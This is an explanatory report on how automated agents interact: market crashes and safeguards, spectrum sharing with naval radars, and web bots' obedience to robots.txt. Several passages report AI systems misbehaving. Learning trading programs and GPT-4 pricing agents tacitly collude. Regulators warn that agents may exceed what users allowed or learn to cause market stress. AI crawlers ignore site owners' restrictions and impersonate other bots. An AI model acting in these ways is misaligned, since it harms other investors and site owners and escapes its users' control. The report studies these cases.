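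CME disputed the regulators' emphasis on the large sale, according to Fortune (2016). In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and kept moving them so that almost none would be filled, a form of deception called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders that day. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

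That admission came in a settlement and is weak evidence about the cause of the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order to the millisecond and found that imbalances so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 pm New York time, shortly before the steepest fall began, which also fits poorly with the government's case. Aldrich and colleagues think the large sale, in an already unsettled market, is enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, the risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

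Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, point to the number of separate exchanges as a cause of the crash. Traders normally keep prices in line by buying on one exchange and selling on another. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this stopped working just before the crash, and the shares whose prices first drifted apart were the first to collapse. A seller on one exchange could then reach only the buyers there. This explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since it concerns why so few buyers turned up for a sale that somebody else had started.

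The pause may get too much credit for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large share fund arrived later and later during the crash, so some traders were probably looking at old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Since the pause and the labels came so close together, researchers can't separate their effects using records from one afternoon.

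### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 one American firm, Knight Capital, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause is much clearer than in 2010. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes it step by step:

1. Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight.
2. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old function's on-switch.
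3. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server ran the old function. Its check for whether an order had already been filled no longer worked, so it kept sending more.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those run the old function too.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

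The failure was inside Knight. A protocol between agents would not have helped, because the other traders understood Knight's orders and filled them. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the failure, or someone reading the 97 automated error emails that Knight's system sent to staff before the market opened.

In November 2010 the SEC had already adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it relied on people watching a screen and hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the position grew steadily to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million in about one second.

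### The protocols that followed

| Protocol | What it does | When it came in |
|---|---|---|
| CME's short pause | Stops trading for a few seconds when a chain of automatic sales threatens | Before the flash crash |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Halts all US share trading after a large fall in one day | After the 1987 crash; stricter from 2013 |
| Price bands | Block trades too far from a share's recent price | After the flash crash, from 2013 |
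| Pre-trade risk checks | Make brokers' computers reject orders that break set limits | After the flash crash, before Knight |
| European testing and labelling | Makes firms test algorithms, label their orders and have an off-switch | After both, across the EU from 2018 |

CME's pause is designed around stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. IFM (2011) explains that the exchange pauses trading when this chain would carry the price outside a set range. CME didn't need to predict Waddell & Reed's program to build the pause, which supports agreeing early on a simple way to stop agents, even while nobody knows how they will interact.

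The market-wide circuit breaker wasn't triggered on 6 May 2010, because the market never fell the 10% then required. Under rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Price bands apply to each company's shares separately. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, the shares can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes. With these bands, Accenture's shares couldn't have fallen from $40 to a cent in three minutes.

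The bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. Normally, if a fund costs less than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares in it until the prices match. That morning many of the shares had opened late or halted, so traders couldn't tell what a basket was worth or protect themselves by selling what was in it. Many stayed away, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Each halt followed the rule, but together the halts disrupted the trading that normally keeps fund prices close to the value of their holdings. IFM notes that even CME's five-second pause in 2010 briefly broke the link between futures and shares.

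Kirilenko and colleagues favoured short pauses followed by coordinated reopenings. US exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen along similar lines.

Trading halts worked worse in China. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market triggered both twice in the first four trading days, and the government dropped the system. Because the two levels were so close, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry before the second. The American circuit breaker went off four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, without a similar rush to sell, but prices kept falling for days. A halt can give buyers time to arrive when a fall has no cause outside the market, but it can't do much when the cause is real bad news, such as a pandemic.

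Pre-trade checks also have a mixed record. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion, and was able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. According to the British regulators who later fined the bank, its controls blocked $255 billion of the order and passed the other $189 billion to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The checks and the cancellation prevented a far larger loss, but the mistaken sales still made several European markets drop.

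Besides setting limits, the European rules require a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and again after any substantial change. The firm must also be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once. Each order carries codes identifying the algorithm that decided on it and the one that carried it out, a practice that Germany had begun earlier. The exchange and the regulator can see these codes but other traders can't, so the codes help people investigate afterwards but don't help agents coordinate while trading. Aldrich and colleagues complained that researchers had no access to the specifications of the algorithms active in 2010. With the codes, investigators at least know which firm to ask for them.

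Testing is more useful for preventing a failure like Knight Capital's than for preventing a flash crash. A firm can check whether its own program stops when it should, but it doesn't have its competitors' programs to test with it.

### Programs that learn to collude

All these protocols assume that failures are visible. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a failure in which trading looks calm but other investors get worse prices. They found that programs that learn by trial and error can end up sharing extra profits without sending each other messages.

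Suppose two traders know that an asset is really worth $12 more than its usual price, and that each unit anyone buys raises the price by $1. If each buys three units, the price rises by $6, and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. If each buys four, the price rises by $8 and each makes only 4 × $4 = $16. The table gives the first trader's profit before the second's:

| | Second buys 3 | Second buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
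| **First buys 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **First buys 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

In a single round, each trader earns more by buying four, whatever the other does, so competition leads to $16 each. In repeated rounds, though, each can punish the other. A trader who buys four while the other buys three gains $2. If the other then buys four for the next two rounds, both make $16 instead of $18 in each. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, the cheat's losses are worth $1.90 + $1.81 = $3.71, so cheating doesn't pay. Neither trader sees the other's orders, but both see the price. A rise of $7 instead of $6 reveals the cheating, unless other people's trades are large and random enough to hide it.

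The experiment used a richer version of this market, with two learning programs, a trader who bought and sold at random, a market maker and a group of investors who ignored short-term news. Every round had a new asset, whose true value only the programs knew. They remembered nothing except the last round's price and value. Each program kept a table of how good each order size seemed in each situation, and after every round it updated one entry:

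new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the programs mostly chose at random, but over time they relied more on the table. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and each continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

The programs earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of settings, for two reasons. When there was little random trading, they learned something like the punishment strategy above. They traded cautiously until the price moved too much, then placed larger orders for a while.

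When random trading was heavy, prices no longer revealed who had cheated, yet the programs still traded too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order happens to lose a lot of money, the program lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If the order happens to make a lot, the program repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. As a result, only the underestimates persist. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the one that relies on detecting cheating "artificial intelligence".

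Both mechanisms made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the example, the price reflects $8 of the $12 when the traders compete and only $6 when they collude, so whoever sells to them gets too little. Having more programs in the market reduced collusion under both mechanisms.

The journalist Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. Dou and colleagues accept that a stricter definition used by other economists might exclude the learning flaw. But the sellers lose the same money whatever economists call it, and the lack of an agreement makes the problem hard for regulators because competition law depends on finding communication or shared intent.

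A stronger objection is that real programs may never reach that point. Yang (2025), an economist who discussed the paper at a workshop, doubted that firms train for so long or have enough data, and pointed out that market conditions keep changing. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during American trading hours, that would take from three and a half to about 8,500 years.

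Dou and colleagues answer that firms train their programs in simulated markets, where rounds run quickly. That solves the problem of time, but their two programs learned together in the same market, whereas rival firms train separately. In the Hanabi experiments, agents that cooperated well with their training partners often failed with strangers, and programs that had learned to collude in different simulators might fail in the same way. The learning flaw doesn't depend on a partner, so it seems more likely than the punishment strategy to persist in a real market.

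Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work from 2026 in which programs that set shop prices learned to charge more than the competitive price after much less training. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies the same question in programs that split up large sales, as Waddell & Reed's program did in 2010. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and nobody has yet caught learning programs colluding on a real stock exchange. Catching them would be hard because cautious trading is legal and firms have innocent reasons for it.

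### Language models with brokerage accounts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on high prices when they competed to sell a product, without any trial-and-error training in a market. The agents' instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high prices went. Although the agents set prices in a simulated shop market rather than trading shares, the result weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn.

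In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models trade through an order book in roles such as market maker or long-term investor. The models kept to their roles, and the simulated market produced bubbles like those in real markets. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could make many agents act alike.

There is little evidence from trading with real money. In autumn 2025 a contest called Alpha Arena gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, and four lost money. The models are now well out of date, and the accounts were too small to affect market prices, so the contest is weak evidence of what happens when such agents are common.

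Ordinary investors can already connect an agent to their savings through Alpaca, an American brokerage whose Model Context Protocol server lets a language model place orders. Suppose 100,000 people each let an agent manage 20 shares of one company, and each agent has a 2% chance of selling in any given minute. If the agents decide independently, about 2,000 of them sell each minute, almost always between 1,850 and 2,150. If they all run on the same model and react to the same headline in the same way, they might do nothing for 49 minutes and then sell all two million shares in the fiftieth. The average rate of selling is the same, but the market maker has to find buyers for 50 times as many shares at once.

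Each of those orders would pass pre-trade checks, because it is small and comes from a customer who owns the shares. European labels are meant for trading firms and identify each firm's algorithm, so they wouldn't show that thousands of customers' agents share a model. Price bands would still work, since they depend only on the price. Among the protocols built for older programs, those that don't depend on who is trading or why are likely to carry over best.

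Regulators have so far mostly issued warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that many firms could take similar positions because they use the same few models. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending this. FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, listed risks of AI agents in its December 2025 oversight report, including that agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user meant to allow. A brokerage can limit the second risk by capping what an agent may spend or sell, if the cap can block an order, which Knight's $2 million limit could not do.

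## Does a central coordinator protect existing radio users?

Since January 2020, American companies have run commercial wireless networks on frequencies that naval radars also use, in the 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz (MHz) band called the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). When a radar comes within range, an automated coordinator identifies transmitters that could disturb it and orders them off the channel. The coordinators follow fixed rules and do not learn. CBRS tests central coordination at full scale with real radars, whereas the evidence on managed junctions comes almost entirely from simulation.

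DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held two contests in which rival radios had to share frequencies by adapting to each other, without a central coordinator to assign channels.

### Three tiers of users

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of the airwaves, settled the band's rules in 2015. They put users in three tiers:

1. **Incumbents** include naval radars and satellite ground stations. Everyone else must avoid interfering with them.
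2. **Priority licence holders** bought county licences, which the FCC auctioned in 2020. The rules protect them from the free tier and from neighbouring licence holders on the same channel.
3. **General users** pay nothing for a licence and may use any channel that is free in their area, including one that a licence holder has bought but isn't using there. The rules don't protect them from anyone, including each other.

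*Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of the band's radios were using the free tier in July 2026. The think tank New America calculated the figure from one coordinator's data.

### How a radar gets its channel

Several companies run coordinators, which engineers call spectrum access systems. *zkSAS* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs for checking their work, and Caromi, Hale and colleagues, in *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

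1. A base station registers its location and other details with a coordinator and asks for a channel. The coordinator grants the request if the total interference would stay within the limits.
2. A sensor on the coast detects a ship's radar and tells the coordinator which protection area and channel the radar is using. For some other sites the military gives notice through an online portal, and a few areas have permanent protection.
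3. The coordinator looks up a "move list", which it has calculated in advance, of the stations that must leave that channel.
4. The stations on the list switch to another channel or stop transmitting. The channel must be clear within five minutes.

Stations receive the instruction to move at their next check-in. Those near the coast check in every couple of minutes and those far inland every few hours, according to *Negative Impacts of Higher Power Operation on the Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, a paper by Spectrum for the Future, which campaigns for the band's current users.

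The ship's crew don't have to do anything, because their radar transmits powerful pulses that the sensors can detect. Drone coordinators, by contrast, have trouble with pilots who never file a flight plan. A satellite ground station that only receives transmits nothing for a sensor to detect, so the coordinator needs its location in advance.

The sensors also need protection from commercial interference. According to *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (2026), they must detect a radar with at least 99% probability even when its signal is very weak. The total commercial interference reaching a sensor therefore has to stay at about a hundredth of the power of the weakest radar signal it must detect. As a result, commercial networks lose some coverage near the sensors even when no ship is nearby. A federal advisory report recommended exploring alternatives to the sensors, according to a summary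 by the cable industry group NCTA.

Five minutes can also be a large share of a radar's time on a channel. Caromi and colleagues analysed recordings from naval bases in San Diego and Norfolk, Virginia, and found that half of the radar's stays on a channel lasted 20 minutes or less. During a 20-minute stay, commercial users could still be on the channel for a quarter of the time without breaking the rules.

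### How much interference is too much

Engineers measure weak signals in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Each drop of 10 dBm divides the power by ten. The total interference reaching a naval radar must stay below −144 dBm in a 10 MHz channel, or about four billionths of a billionth of a watt.

Suppose every station on the channel adds −160 dBm at the radar. Their powers add up, so n stations together produce

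−160 + 10 × log₁₀(n) dBm

With 39 stations the total is −144.1 dBm, just within the limit. A fortieth raises it to −143.98 dBm, which exceeds the limit, so that station must move. If one station near the shore contributes −145 dBm, it uses as much of the allowance as 32 of the others, and only eight others can stay. Moving it makes room for 31 more.

Each station in the example is harmless alone, but none can detect how many others there are. Together they could clog the channel even if each one works properly, just as a few dozen cars driving cautiously can block a district. Better receivers wouldn't solve this, because somebody still has to add up the load from all the stations.

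The real calculation is harder because signal strength varies over time. The total should stay below the −144 dBm limit at least 95% of the time at every point in the protected area, since the ship could be anywhere in it. For an area off New York, Caromi and colleagues simulated 80,000 stations and drew 2,000 random values for the signal loss on each path, using a terrain model.

Random draws give slightly different move lists each time. In another test, the team generated 100 lists for 22,000 simulated stations around San Diego and found that a margin of 1.5 decibels covered the differences. This means the calculated interference could exceed the limit by about 40% by chance. Official tests of the commercial coordinators allow for a margin of this kind.

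The calculation also depends on things nobody measures. *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) lists several unknowns in its own version of the calculation, including how much power each station actually uses, whether it is on and which way its antenna points.

### Loosening the protection

The first rules protected the radars too much. Eleven naval ports had permanent protection that could affect stations up to 25 kilometres inland. Soon after commercial service began, the coordinators reported that this protection ruled out outdoor use in large parts of several coastal cities, according to the agency that manages the federal government's use of the airwaves (NTIA, 2020). The Defense Department reviewed its needs and agreed to suspend part of the protection provisionally, but kept the right to restore it if "significant or persistent interference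 is reported".

In March 2020, less than three months after full commercial service began, NTIA changed the map that coordinators use. This is a point in favour of deploying first and correcting errors later. The change was easy because a handful of coordinators control every station, so one new map file changed what all the stations near the affected ports could do.

In June 2024 NTIA went further and asked the FCC to let coordinators use less cautious assumptions. They could assume that a station transmits 80% of the time and carries 20% of its maximum traffic, so that its average power is 16% of the maximum. They could also use typical rather than cautious estimates of signal loss, and allow for buildings and trees around low antennas. McGillivray and colleagues show that, around the Norfolk protection area, the distance within which the coordinator must consider higher-power stations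 with tall antennas falls from 368 kilometres to 80.

In the example above, the 16% assumption alone would let 248 stations stay instead of 39. But if all 248 carried 60% of their maximum traffic on a busy evening, interference would be three times the limit. The change is therefore safe only if the networks usually carry as little traffic as NTIA assumes, or if the other parts of the calculation are still conservative enough to make up the difference.

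NTIA (2024) estimated that the changes would let coordinators authorise uninterrupted service for about 72 million more people, for a total of 240 million. NTIA proposed the changes itself, and its estimate includes everyone who lives in the affected areas, whether or not they use the band.

### No reported interference

Spectrum for the Future writes that there have been "zero reported instances of interference" with military radar, although more than 1,000 operators have installed over 430,000 base stations. The group used the figure in a study it commissioned and released in March 2026 to argue against changing the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponent Studies* (2026).

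Many stations are too far from a protected area to test whether the coordinator works, so the total number of stations overstates how hard the test has been. Counties affected by protected areas had 128,351 active stations in January 2023, according to a government study reported by Fierce Network.

A lack of interference reports is also weaker evidence than a measurement. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the background noise shortens the radar's maximum range by about 16%. The crew would then miss some distant objects but might not notice, and if they did, they might blame the weather or their equipment. The Navy would also have good reason not to publish where its radars work badly.

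The government has been trying to measure the protection directly. At the Defense Department's request, a federal test network called NASCTN placed sensors around Norfolk and San Diego, with another in Colorado for comparison. *Citizen’s Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 30 March 2025. At noon UTC, a sensor in Hampton, near Norfolk, recorded normal commercial traffic between 3,640 and 3,650 MHz. An hour later it recorded a strong signal, probably a radar, and no commercial traffic.

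That is what the sensor should record if the coordinator is working. But two readings an hour apart don't show that the stations left within five minutes. The sensors also can't check the −144 dBm limit directly, because their own electronic noise is about −98 dBm in a channel of the same width.

NASCTN originally planned to test directly whether the system follows the FCC's rules, but the extra data it was counting on "did not come to fruition", according to its reply to a comment on the test plan (NASCTN, 2024). Its 2023 presentation also included a separate task on how well the coastal sensors perform in the field, which is not among the three main tasks in the 2024 version.

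Sanders and Schumann (2026) report in *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* that by August 2026 the programme had collected more than 20 sensor-years of data and run tests with federal systems in the harbours at Norfolk and San Diego. They say it has also measured the time-critical part, the full response from a radar's arrival to a clear channel, but they give no figures. Those figures would be much better evidence than the absence of complaints. For now, it seems likely that the coordinators protect the radars well, but the public evidence is mainly calculations.

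### Proposals to change the band

The rules could soon change again. A budget law passed in July 2025 requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and doesn't exempt this band, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). The FCC has also asked for comments on raising the power limits. In 2019, AT&T proposed a limit 32 times the present maximum, and in 2021, Dish, another carrier, proposed one 320 times the present maximum.

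In the earlier example, a station with 32 times the power would add −145 dBm instead of −160 dBm and use about 80% of the radar's allowance. One with 320 times the power would use about eight times the allowance. The coordinator could still protect the radar by moving these stations first, but officials would have to redraw the protection areas to include powerful stations much further inland.

Free-tier users could lose more. They must stay off a licence holder's channel in the area around its stations, and Spectrum for the Future's study estimates that these areas would roughly double in size under AT&T's proposal and triple under Dish's. The study is a simulation from a group with a stake in the result, but it also describes one real case. Powerful Canadian transmitters, which an American coordinator can't move, repeatedly disrupted an Ohio internet provider on the same frequencies from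 at least 80 kilometres away.

In March 2026 Senators Ben Ray Luján and Deb Fischer urged the FCC to keep the present limits, partly because rural internet providers rely on the band (Lujan and Fischer, 2026). Neenan reports that supporters still feared higher power limits or an auction in October. The coordinators would enforce the present rules or the changed ones equally well, since they protect whichever users the rules specify.

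### Rival radios that announce their plans

In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019, teams built radio networks that used machine learning to share frequencies with rival networks in a large radio emulator. GatorWings, a University of Florida team, won the final in October 2019, according to DARPA's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*.

DARPA and the teams developed a common message language for the networks. When a network published a message, all its rivals received it immediately. In one of the most widely used messages, a network announced when it would transmit and on which frequencies. It could also include the transmitter's location and power, so that distant networks could reuse the same frequencies. The messages travelled by cable, so they always arrived and never caused interference. Rival networks outdoors might not have such a reliable link.

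The scoring rewarded teams for getting their own data through and for helping other teams do the same. *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) explains how it also protected incumbents. A simulated satellite ground station measured the total interference from all the teams and sent them regular reports. If the total crossed a threshold, the teams lost points until they had kept it below a stricter threshold for a set time. Simulated radars didn't announce their transmission pattern, so the teams had to learn it and transmit in the gaps.

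Yim and colleagues cite a case in which devices had to detect radars themselves. When Wi-Fi began using frequencies around 5 GHz, it interfered with weather radars that warn of dangerous winds, because the devices didn't sense the radars properly. In the 3.5 GHz band, dedicated sensors detect radars, so protection doesn't rely on every cheap device doing it.

### Did the shared language help?

The contest couldn't answer this because DARPA's emulator couldn't run the same match with the language turned off. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues therefore built a simpler test for *SC2 CIL*, using real radios and simulated announcements. Between 8 and 40 pairs of radios shared 32 channels, and each pair chose a channel at random every second. If two pairs transmitted on the same channel, over 99% of their messages were lost.

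When turned on, announcements gave each pair the number of other pairs, N, that had chosen its channel. The pair then transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise stayed silent. When two pairs chose the same channel, for example, each transmitted half the time, so exactly one transmitted in half of the clashes. Without announcements, both would have failed in every such clash.

Stojadinovic and colleagues ran the experiment 500 times for 60 seconds each. Announcements raised throughput by about 5% with 8 pairs and by over 12% with 40. These figures appear to be percentage points of the theoretical maximum, because they are close to the gains predicted from the rules of the test. The table gives those predictions and what a coordinator could achieve by assigning the channels.

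| Pairs sharing 32 channels | Random choice | Announce and back off | Coordinator assigns channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| 16 | 62% | 71% | 100% |
| 28 | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| 40 | 29% | 43% | 80% |

With 40 pairs, announcements should let almost 50% more data through, so the language helped more than "12%" suggests. But a coordinator would do far better in every row, largely because the simple rule in the test never let a pair switch to an empty channel. The contest's learning radios could make better use of the announcements, but nobody measured how much of the gap they closed.

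The test also relied on every radio following the rule. When two pairs that follow it interfere with each other, each gets its message through a quarter of the time. If one pair always transmits while the other follows the rule, the first succeeds half the time and the second never does. If both always transmit, neither gets anything through. As in the crossing game, a radio that never yields does better than a rival that does. DARPA reduced the incentive to break the rule by giving teams credit for their rivals' success, but a phone company gets no such credit when a competitor's calls go through.

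### What happened when adaptive radios met

DARPA's earlier Spectrum Challenge, whose final was in 2014, had no shared language. In one of its two tournaments, three teams at a time shared a channel. The team that sent the most packets of data won and added the runner-up's packets to its own total, which gave it a reason not to drown out everyone else. In the other tournament, two teams raced to send 15,000 packets and could jam each other. According to IEEE Spectrum, jamming in the preliminary round was sometimes so heavy that neither team got anything through, and DARPA had to adjust the contest.

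In the final, one team began its transmission by drawing its logo in the display of radio frequencies. The team was not trying to jam its opponent, but the logo somehow stopped the opponent's program from starting. This surprised both teams and the organiser, Yiftach Eisenberg, who said that nobody could have predicted or tested for it.

Emulators have since become more realistic. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) recreates a mobile network at Waikiki Beach in Honolulu that must change channel or shut down when a ship's radar appears. Engineers can rehearse a ship's arrival repeatedly in a model like this without disturbing a real ship. But the logo caused trouble only in combination with one particular rival's program, and an emulator can reveal such a clash only if it includes both programs.

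## Do agents on the web respect signals they are free to ignore?

The coordinators that protect naval radars can order a transmitter off a channel, but nobody has that power over visitors to the open web. A website can publish rules for automated visitors, but whoever runs the visitor decides whether to follow them. The rules are usually short text files written for machines, so misreading is rarely the main problem. Most measurements of compliance cover simple bots that download pages, while the newest protocols and lawsuits concern agents built on language models.

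### robots.txt

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds, often for a search engine. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a way to give crawlers instructions in 1994, after a badly behaved one overloaded his server. The owner of a site puts a plain text file called robots.txt at its top level, and a cooperative crawler reads it before fetching other pages. A short one might look like this:

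```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The first two lines let Google's crawler read the whole site. The asterisk stands for every other bot, and the lines below it are requests for those bots to stay out of the members' area and wait 30 seconds between pages.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal specification of robots.txt, RFC 9309, in 2022. It leaves out the crawl delay, though many sites use one. It also states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. If robots.txt disallows /members/ and a bot requests a page there anyway, the server will send it unless the owner has protected the page another way, such as with a password.

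Marro, Chan and colleagues argue in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) that a voluntary system such as robots.txt works when both sides' incentives are sufficiently aligned. The major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, and they have good reason to stay on good terms with the sites they list. But a company that wants as much text as possible benefits from every page it takes against the owner's wishes. Clearer rules would do little to change that company's behaviour, because it already understands the current ones.

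### What bots did when the rules changed

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured compliance on 36 websites run by their institution, Duke University. They collected about 3.9 million requests over 40 days in February and March 2025 and studied 130 bots that gave their names.

They also tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The first restricted almost nothing. They asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages in the second, asked most bots to keep to one area in the third, and asked most bots to stay out in the fourth. Eight bots, including Google's, were exempt from the last two restrictions. The table shows the share of requests that complied.

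| Bot | Promises to follow robots.txt? | 30-second delay | One area only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
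| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| **Average, all types of bot** | | **62%** | **31%** | **26%** |

Compliance fell as the restrictions got stricter, but the delay figures overstate compliance. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and a bot that visited only once counted as complying.

The averages for the stricter rules may make bots look worse than they are, because they give more weight to bots that make more requests. Suppose ten bots obey a ban and each makes five requests, all for robots.txt, which they may always read. An eleventh ignores the ban and fetches 950 pages. Only 5% of requests comply, although ten of the 11 bots obeyed the ban. The share of requests that comply matters to someone paying for the server, but the share of bots that comply is a better guide to whether the convention still holds.

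Some apparent disobedience could also come from outdated copies of robots.txt, because a bot that rarely checks the file will keep following the old version after the owner changes it. Google's guideline is to check every 24 hours, but on three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked again within a week. In each of the two strictest tests, 15 of the 47 bots never opened the file.

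Applebot's 4% may reflect a different reading of the rules. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot if a file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot. Googlebot was exempt, so Applebot may have applied the same exemption to itself.

The study is good evidence that a site owner can't rely on robots.txt to keep bots out. It is weaker evidence about any one company today, since it tested a single site in early 2025. It also provides little evidence about bots that hide what they are. Kim and colleagues found signs that some bots used the names of other bots that had more access, which would make the bots they impersonated look less obedient.

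### The cost to Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that its bandwidth use for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. The growth came mainly from automated programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

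Bots cost more to serve than people because they read different pages. When many people look up the same news event, the foundation can serve them all from a copy stored nearby. A bot that works through the whole encyclopedia requests thousands of obscure pages that nobody nearby has opened recently, so the main data centres have to serve them. If bots account for 35% of page views and 65% of the expensive traffic, a bot's page view causes on average about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a person's.

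Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free, so the Wikimedia Foundation objects to the load from bots rather than the copying. This is a case of clogging, because a single bot reading at a moderate pace would do no harm, but the foundation has to pay for the combined traffic, partly with readers' donations.

### Neither crawler nor visitor

An agent asked to find a quiet kettle for under $50 might open four pages on a shop's website. That is about as many as a person would read, and the visit is for one customer who may buy something. A crawler would go through the whole catalogue to build a database. Browsers also fetch pages at a person's request, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt first.

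But the agent also differs somewhat from an ordinary visitor. Its user may never see the shop's advertisements or recommendations, and it can fill in a hundred forms in the time a person takes to fill in one. It also does things that robots.txt can't describe. A site can use the file to ask a bot not to fetch a page, but not to say that an agent may check which seats are free on a flight and must ask its user before paying.

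The crawl delay shows how poorly the old rules fit agents. A crawler that waits 30 seconds between requests can read at most 2,880 pages a day. If 10,000 people each send an agent to read one page during the same minute, every agent respects the delay, but the site has to serve more than three times that many pages in a minute.

ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI bot in the table, fetches pages when a user's question requires them. It fully obeyed the total ban, but under the partial ban it sent only 13% of its requests to the permitted area. The study's category of AI assistants had exactly the same three scores, so it contained little besides this bot, and we can't generalize from one bot to how such agents behave.

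### Saying what a page may be used for

The IETF's AI Preferences group is working on labels that say how an AI system may use a page once it has it. In a draft dated 19 August, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two. The label "train-ai" covers using a page to train a model that generates content, and "search" covers using it to direct people to the original. A news site that wants readers from search engines but doesn't want to supply training data could write:

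```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

A companion draft would let owners put these labels in robots.txt or send them with each page. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. For example, if a site allows training but a label on one photograph forbids it, that photograph may not be used for training.

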